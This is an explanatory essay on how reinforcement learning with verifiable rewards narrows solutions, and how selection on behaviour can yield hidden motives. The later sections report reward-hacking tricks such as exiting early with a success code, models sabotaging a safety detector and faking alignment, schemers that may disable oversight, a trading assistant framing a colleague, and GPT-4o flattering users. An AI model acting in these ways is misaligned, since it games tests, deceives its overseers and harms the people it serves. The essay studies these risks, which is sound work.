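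Average pass@k can fall even when a model learns to solve new problems, because losses on other problems can outweigh the gains. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked individual problems to measure gains and losses separately. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, with eight attempts per problem. Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems later became unsolved. Some of these changes must be due to chance. If a model has a constant 0.2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 60% chance of failing all 256 attempts, and even then a 40% chance of solving the problem at least once in the next 256.

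Later training did more harm than good. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, average success on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. By the end, problems the model solved at least seven times out of eight had 64% of the training weight, up from 16%. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) similarly finds that learning on hard problems can extend what a model can solve, while forgetting on easy ones hides the gain. But it also finds that the model's internal features hardly change during training, which fits the sceptics' view. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a model's internal representations of arithmetic errors.

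The subtitle of *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), "Every pass@1 Gain Has a pass@k Price", is too strong as a rule about benchmark averages. In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and plain GRPO raised its multi-attempt scores on five of seven mathematics sets, including MATH-500, where the score rose from 88.8% to 93.0%. On the same set, Chen and colleagues found that GRPO scored below the base model at every number of attempts they reported from 8 to 256, and that it lowered pass@256 from 96.2% to 93.0%.

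The conflict may come from differences in training or in how the evaluator finds the final answer. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer in any marked box, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. Some of the apparent improvement from RLVR therefore comes from the model learning where to put its answer.

Yue and colleagues' measurements seem sound, but they don't fully support the broader conclusion. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) interprets a crossover as evidence of how training redistributes probability across problems, not of an absolute ceiling. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests that RLVR mostly sharpens what a model already does well and may unlock new behaviour on problems just beyond that. The open models in these before-and-after comparisons are mostly small, so it is unknown how often this happens in flagship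 models.

### Equal rewards and unequal shares

Training can also make a model lose some correct solutions to a problem it still solves. This doesn't happen in the idealised loop, where a pass-or-fail check gives every correct answer the same reward and so keeps their proportions fixed. If the only two correct answers have probabilities of 30% and 10%, removing the wrong answers and retraining gives 75% and 25%, which is the same three-to-one ratio.

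Gradient training behaves differently. Suppose each of the two answers has one adjustable number in a softmax, all wrong answers share a third, and training follows the slope of average success exactly. A correct answer's number then rises at the rate

p × (1 − P),

where p is that answer's probability and P is the total chance of success. The likelier answer rises faster, which increases its lead, which makes it rise faster still. By the time success reaches 90%, the answers have probabilities of 80% and 10%. At 99% they have 95% and 4%. The reward never distinguished between them, and both count as perfect.

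Random sampling adds to this, because an answer that doesn't appear in a group gets no direct push up. d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, make the same argument and tested it with ModeBench, a set of tasks with many valid solutions, such as colouring a graph. Its checker reports which solution an answer uses as well as whether it is correct. Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct answers to the same problem use different solutions:

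1 − Σq²,

where q is each solution's share of the correct answers. In the two-answer example, it falls from 0.375 to 0.08.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR methods on five kinds of task, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model solved 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with one of the methods, it did so on as few as 22.

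Flagship models also repeat the same solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol gave eight correct answers to each of 128 graph-colouring problems, but averaged only 1.16 different colourings per problem. On the Python tasks, 512 attempts per problem found under 2% of the known solutions. These results don't show that RLVR caused the repetition, because d'Aliberti and colleagues had no version of the model from before that training to compare.

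Losing alternatives may eventually damage accuracy too. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) found that accuracy dropped abruptly late in training under five common methods, in both Qwen and Phi models. They define a strategy as a group of solutions that training makes more or less likely together. They argue that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) concentrates the model's probability for each problem on one strategy, until the model has too few strategies left to stay accurate.

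Narrowing doesn't always end this way. Chen and colleagues saw accuracy on new problems level off without a sudden drop, and d'Aliberti and colleagues found that it held steady or improved as solutions disappeared. Huang, Xu and Li themselves expect occasional runs to escape this outcome.

### Keeping the model close to its starting point

Many training methods penalise divergence from the original model, but the usual penalty, reverse KL, does little to protect rare solutions. It averages over the new model's outputs, so a solution that the new model has dropped adds nothing to the penalty. Forward KL averages over the original model's outputs. If the original used two styles 90% and 10% of the time and the new model drops the rarer one completely, the penalty is 0.105 nats under reverse KL and infinite under forward KL.

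Li and colleagues used forward KL and Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence, a symmetric alternative, as penalties. They applied the penalty only to problems that the original model nearly always solved. The table gives percentages for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on database queries from the Bird collection. Spider is another collection of database queries.

| Method | Bird, one answer | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, one answer | Spider, pass@16 |
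|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| Forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |
| JS, penalty on every problem | 57.4 | 76.6 | 71.8 | 90.3 |

Forward KL beat reverse KL only on Spider, and the two were practically tied on Bird. Applying the JS penalty to every problem raised pass@16 on Bird above the original model's, but single answers were less accurate than under GRPO. The new methods also differ from the older ones in both the divergence they use and the problems they penalise, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either.

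Huang, Xu and Li prove that a fixed KL or JS penalty can't prevent a model from concentrating on one strategy if that strategy's reward is high enough above the others'. With reverse KL, the best distribution weights each strategy's original probability by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If one strategy succeeds 90% of the time and another 80%, a β of 0.1 multiplies the odds between them by 2.7, and a β of 0.01 multiplies them by 22,000.

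### Rewarding pass@k

Another remedy is to train for pass@k directly. For a problem with success probability p, the slope of pass@k is

k(1 − p)^(k − 1)

times the slope of p itself. With k = 16, this weight is 11.8 for a problem at 2% and 0.0005 for one at 50%, so training concentrates on the hard problem. For any single problem, however, the exact gradient points in the same direction as before and only its length changes. The objective can protect problem B from problem A, but nothing in it favours a second solution to a problem over the first. Chen and colleagues list several methods of this kind and cite an argument that pass@k is better as a diagnostic than as a training objective.

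### Replaying rare solutions

d'Aliberti and colleagues protect solutions directly. Their method stores one correct example of each solution it finds to a training problem and keeps training on the stored examples with equal weight, so a solution that appeared once gets as much practice as one that appeared 1,000 times. It resembles MAP-Elites, which keeps one candidate for each kind.

On Qwen2.5-0.5B, this raised pass@8 by 90% relative to a variant of GRPO and nearly doubled the effective number of solutions. Replaying solutions with equal weights, rather than in proportion to how often each appeared, added about 0.6 solutions per graph-colouring problem and 6.6 points of pass@8.

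A KL penalty could preserve the same variety, but with lower accuracy on average. It did better than replay on two kinds of task where the original model's solutions were already varied. Replay can only preserve solutions that the model has found, and it needs a checker that can distinguish between them, which is easy for graph colourings but hard for essays.

In Mesh Learning, the remedy from Huang, Xu and Li, a second language model suggests several methods for each training problem, so the model being trained doesn't have to find alternatives itself. A penalty stops any one method from dominating. They report gains of up to 13.4 percentage points over other approaches. After training, the model also proposes a method and checks it before answering, so part of the gain may come from that routine.

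### Training on unsolved problems

Once a model has solved a problem in one of eight attempts, more training on that problem can add little to pass@256. A success rate of one in eight makes pass@256 practically 100%, and even if the success was lucky and the true rate is 1%, pass@256 is 92%. Chen and colleagues therefore tried updating only on problems with no success in eight attempts. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on two hard benchmarks, while updating only on problems with more successes tended to lower it.

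When no attempt is correct, the model learns only by making its wrong answers less likely. Standard GRPO provides no learning signal in this case, so the method has to use a fixed penalty for each failure.

The full method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, is less strict. It weights problems by how much they could still add to pass@16, allowing for the uncertainty of having only eight attempts. Problems with zero, one, two and three successes get weights of 6, 2.1, 0.7 and 0.2, and the method skips those with four or more. It also reduces the weight of correct attempts to 0.3. Each cell gives pass@1, then pass@256.

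| Benchmark | Base model | GRPO | Gating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5%, 96.2% | 77.5%, 93.0% | 75.6%, 96.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4%, 53.3% | 10.8%, 46.7% | 9.9%, 63.3% |

Gating lowered single-attempt accuracy by one or two points and recovered the lost coverage, but it rarely raised coverage above the base model's. The ten-point gain in pass@256 on AIME 2025 amounts to three problems out of 30, and on the two other benchmarks pass@256 was equal to the base model's or 0.2 points above it.

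Stopping training early is simpler and achieves part of the same effect. On Minerva, stopping a related method after five passes instead of 20 raised pass@256 from 77.9% to 79.4%, still below the base model's 80.9%. It also lowered single-attempt accuracy from 38.9% to 36.0%.

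## What selection on behaviour leaves undecided about a trained model

A training score depends on what a model does, so two models that do the same thing on every training task get the same score, even if they do it for different reasons. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program rewarded for reaching a door in a maze. In training, all the doors are red. A program that heads for doors and one that heads for red things then earn the same reward, and more training on the same mazes can't separate them. They behave differently only in a maze with a blue door and red objects elsewhere.

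Adding blue doors to the training mazes would weed out the second program. But other programs would still agree with the first on every maze tried, and some of them would differ from it on an untried maze. Such a program could navigate a new maze skilfully and still end up in the wrong place, so it wouldn't necessarily look broken.

### Several motives behind one behaviour

Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner (2022) argues that the common description of reward as the thing a trained model tries to get is usually mistaken. When a robot earns a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, its network was probably responding to the rubbish and the bin, and training strengthens those responses even if the network never represented the reward.

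Turner rejects the objection that selecting for high reward must produce models that want reward. Training selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward, Turner argues, such as reaching the door or reaching something red. Motives can therefore hitchhike just as lines of code can. Evolution similarly selected people for passing on their genes, yet few people have that as their aim.

His reply shows that selection alone doesn't establish that a model wants reward, but Turner accepts that a model could still come to want it. In 2023 he limited the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which include GRPO. He also hadn't analysed what changes when training starts from a language model. This gap is large because a language model has been trained on plenty of text about rewards and tests before it receives its first reward. If it thinks about the score early in training, reward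 can strengthen those thoughts too.

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioural selection model, which treats possible motives as competitors. They ask which patterns of thinking would lead to actions in training that make those patterns survive into the released model. A follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, gives three main answers.

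| Kind | What it aims for | Likely behaviour after release |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness-seeker | reward, or surviving selection | finds new ways to score highly |
| Schemer | long-term power, for the sake of some other goal | may disable oversight or try to take control |
| Kludge | a bundle of things that scored well in training, such as flattering users | repeats old habits, with little skill at unfamiliar strategies |

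All three would exploit a faulty test whenever that raised the score. A model whose only goal was to do the task as intended would score lower on such a test, so selection would disfavour it.

When several motives produce the same behaviour, the outcome depends on how likely each was to begin with, because selection doesn't change the proportions of equally rewarded motives, just as it doesn't change those of equally rewarded answers. This holds only if the rewards are very nearly equal. A motive that starts with a 1% share and gains 1% on its rivals in each of 500 rounds ends up with about 59%. These proportions only roughly describe real training, which adjusts a single network that may contain several motives at once.

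The follow-up post acknowledges that the model leaves out reflection. An AI system might change its motives by thinking about them, and the post says this could turn out to be the main influence on those motives.

### Whether training favours internal search

How likely a motive is before selection depends partly on which kinds of program training finds easily. Hubinger and colleagues use the term "mesa-optimizer" for a network that searches through possible plans and chooses the ones that do best by an objective represented inside the network. That objective could be reaching red things even though the training objective was reaching doors.

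They argue that varied tasks favour this kind of network. Their unit of selection is the bit, and each bit halves the set of remaining possibilities. Let P be the number of bits that training can supply, and N the number of situations that each need a different response. A search procedure that adds x bits in every situation costs f(x) bits to build. Training spreads the remaining bits over the N situations, so each one gets

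(P − f(x))/N + x.

Without search, each situation gets P/N bits. Search therefore helps when N is greater than f(x)/x. A search procedure that takes 300 bits to build and adds 20 bits in each situation is worth building if there are more than 15 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model with questionable assumptions.

Their second argument is about simplicity. A list of every turn in one long maze can take more space than a program that solves any maze. A training method that favours short descriptions might therefore find the general program, even with only one maze to learn from.

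*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022) disputes this. A network has a fixed number of calculations for each output, and trying out many plans uses calculations that could have improved a direct response. Programmers favour short programs because their own time costs more than the computer's, and evolution has to fit a brain's design into a small genome. Gradient descent is under no comparable pressure to keep descriptions short. According to the essay, search could still do better on tasks with no shortcuts, such as random mazes.

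Critics in the comments replied that good problem solvers rarely try many plans. Instead, they break a problem into parts and use analogies. The critics count this as search, but the essay doesn't. Another reply was that simple behaviours occupy more of the space of possible networks, so training from a random starting point is more likely to land on one. The essay's author thinks gradient descent favours a different kind of simplicity, closer to small weights than to short descriptions.

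Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "search" and "simple" mean. Hubinger and colleagues also expected a penalty on running time to make mesa-optimizers less likely, so the two sides are closer than they appear. The argument from fixed computation has probably weakened since 2022, because many language models now write out long reasoning before they answer. Hubinger and colleagues had predicted that saving and reusing intermediate results would make internal search more likely. None of this settles what objective such a search would have.

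### What else a model learns when cheating pays

In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested how rewarding a model for cheating during training affects its other behaviour. They told a pretrained model about ways to cheat on programming tests, either in its prompt or through synthetic documents, and then trained it on tasks from Anthropic's production environments. The tricks included ending the program with a success code before any test ran and returning an object that counts as equal to everything.

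The model learned to cheat and also began to misbehave on unrelated tasks. According to The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie*, it cooperated with imagined bad actors and pretended to share its developers' goals. When the researchers asked it to help write code for their own safety study, it produced a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour. Researchers use the term "emergent misalignment" for this spread from a narrow fault to broad misbehaviour. Further training on human feedback improved the model's behaviour in chat, but it still misbehaved in programming tasks.

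MacDiarmid and colleagues then varied how the training prompt described cheating. The wider misbehaviour fell sharply when the prompt said that cheating was acceptable, a method called inoculation prompting, and increased when the prompt strictly forbade it. Cheating earned the same reward in both cases, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. The proposed explanation is that a model which cheats with permission does not learn to associate cheating with deception and sabotage.

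### Attempts to repeat the result

Three groups tried to reproduce the effect with open models and got mixed results. Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK AI Security Institute, followed the Anthropic design (*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, 2026). Yudelson and Ivanov let models discover exploits for themselves (*Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, 2026). Jose and Stastny used 103 programming problems whose tests were deliberately wrong (*Shallow Beliefs*, 2026).

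| Study | Models | Wider misbehaviour | Effect of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | some, inconsistent | unclear |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B | almost none | forbidding exploits made no difference |
| Jose and Stastny | Llama 3.3 70B | clear | permission prevented it |

In one of Golechha and colleagues' tests, an AI trading assistant could gain influence by framing a human colleague for a legal violation. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model framed the colleague in 65% of trials after one training run and 39% after another that differed only in its random seed. On most other tests, the rates were below 10%.

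Golechha and colleagues suspected that they had used too few exploits. With only three, the simplest solution is to memorise each one, but with many it might be simpler to learn a general habit of seeking reward, which could then affect other behaviour.

Yudelson and Ivanov's results count against that idea. Their tasks required a wide range of exploits, and GPT-OSS learned to replace the program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. The models cheated more on unfamiliar tasks, but they often tried one trick and gave up. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, although they exploited it when they found it. Yudelson and Ivanov think the models had learned a set of tricks, closer to a kludge than to a general drive for reward. They can't rule out that longer training would have changed this.

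A commenter on their post says that several earlier attempts to produce emergent misalignment this way failed and were never published. If so, the published studies make the effect look more common than it is.

Jose and Stastny also tried to give permission in advance. Before training the model to cheat, they trained it on about 56,000 synthetic documents presenting exploits as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then described exploits favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models trained without the documents. A model's stated beliefs are also behaviour, and here they poorly predicted how later training would change the model.

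The documents did work when they introduced a new association. Models that read documents linking exploits with particular ethical views adopted those views when they learned to cheat. Jose and Stastny think documents can add an association more easily than they can override an existing one, such as that between cheating and bad character.

### Misbehaviour that ordinary tests miss

Inoculation, which permits misbehaviour in the training prompt, may hide that misbehaviour as well as prevent it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 harmless-looking answers that matched details of Hitler's life, mixed with 3,000 ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler in 31% of responses to questions in the same format as those answers. When trained with the prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", it almost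 never did so in later tests without a system prompt. Restoring that prompt raised the rate to nearly 100%. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters triggered the persona at substantial rates.

These models learned from fixed examples. Training a model on its own attempts, as Anthropic did, may be safer. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give false answers to trivia questions. When it had trained on its own outputs, the original training prompt triggered wider misbehaviour in about 12% of answers, compared with about 22% when it had trained on another model's. Similar and opposite prompts no longer triggered any. Dubiński and colleagues still consider inoculation useful, as long as developers don't treat passing standard tests as proof that the problem is gone.

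### The GPT-4o update

Developers also select among finished versions of a model when they decide which one to release. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive plans, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), its second account, said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. A thumbs-up can reward a helpful answer or a merely pleasing one, much as the maze reward fitted both doors and red things.

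The final checks did not correct this. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks included no specific test for flattery. OpenAI went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision. The trial was a weak safeguard because it relied on much the same signal as the new reward, users' immediate approval, so a version that had learned to please users in training would probably please them in the trial too.

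### How much a release decision can select

Choosing one of eight versions of a model makes any kind of version at most eight times as likely to be released, which amounts to at most three bits of selection, as in best-of-n. If one version in a million had learned to recognise a particular test and behave deceptively on it, the choice would raise the chance of releasing such a version to at most eight in a million.

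Training on the same test can apply far more selection, because it adjusts the model thousands of times. If each update raised the odds of the deceptive behaviour by just 1%, about 1,400 updates would turn odds of one in a million into even odds, a shift of about 20 bits. Real updates are less regular, but the comparison shows why a test that is fairly safe for choosing between versions can be dangerous as a training signal.

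Choosing one of eight versions applies up to three bits of selection, which is enough to favour a trait that is already common. If a fifth of versions flatter users, at least one of the eight will do so 83% of the time, and if the test rewards flattery, such a version may well win. If each round's winner becomes the starting point for the next eight versions, five rounds can apply up to 15 bits.

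A test also becomes weaker evidence when developers keep using it to choose versions, because of the optimizer's curse. If eight equally good versions each have a 70% chance of answering a question correctly, and their errors are independent, the best score on a 200-question test will average about 74.6%. The winner would score about 70% on a fresh test.

Passing the same test is weaker evidence that a model is sound when developers have used the test to repair the model. Suppose 10% of versions have a hidden fault, and a test catches the fault 90% of the time and never fails a sound version. Among versions that pass, about 1.1% are faulty. That share stays the same if the developer discards the failures and trains replacements without using the test. But if the developer trains each failing version until it passes, and half of these versions lose the fault while the other half keep it but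 learn to pass, 5.5% of the passing versions are faulty.

Dubiński and colleagues found something similar when they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 helpful, harmless conversations. The model's misbehaviour almost disappeared on standard questions, but it was about ten times as common when the prompt asked for answers formatted as code. Even then the rate was only 0.41%, so the second round of training had removed most of the problem.

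### Competition between developers

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that selection also acts on AI systems across the economy. AI systems vary, inherit features from earlier ones and spread unequally, as organisms do. Competing companies and armed forces will tend to adopt systems that get results with little supervision. Hendrycks expects this to favour systems that deceive people and gain power when that helps them spread, even if nobody wants those traits. He proposes careful design of AI systems' motives, limits on what they can do, and institutions that encourage cooperation.

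The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* that this process is closer to domestication. People decide which systems to copy, and they can choose obedient ones, as breeders chose docile animals. So selfish traits need not prevail, even in a fiercely competitive market. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without human supervision would be very dangerous.

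The GPT-4o episode gives each side some support. Users' approval favoured a trait OpenAI didn't want, so human choice didn't guarantee a good result. But OpenAI noticed the problem and withdrew the update within days, which natural selection can't do. A hidden trait would be harder to remove this way, because nobody would know to complain about it.

The limit on choosing between versions applies to markets too. A customer who picks one of eight competing models applies at most three bits of selection, so the market alone would take many rounds to make a rare trait common. The trait could spread much faster if developers used sales or user ratings as a training signal, because every update would then push the model towards whatever sells or rates well.
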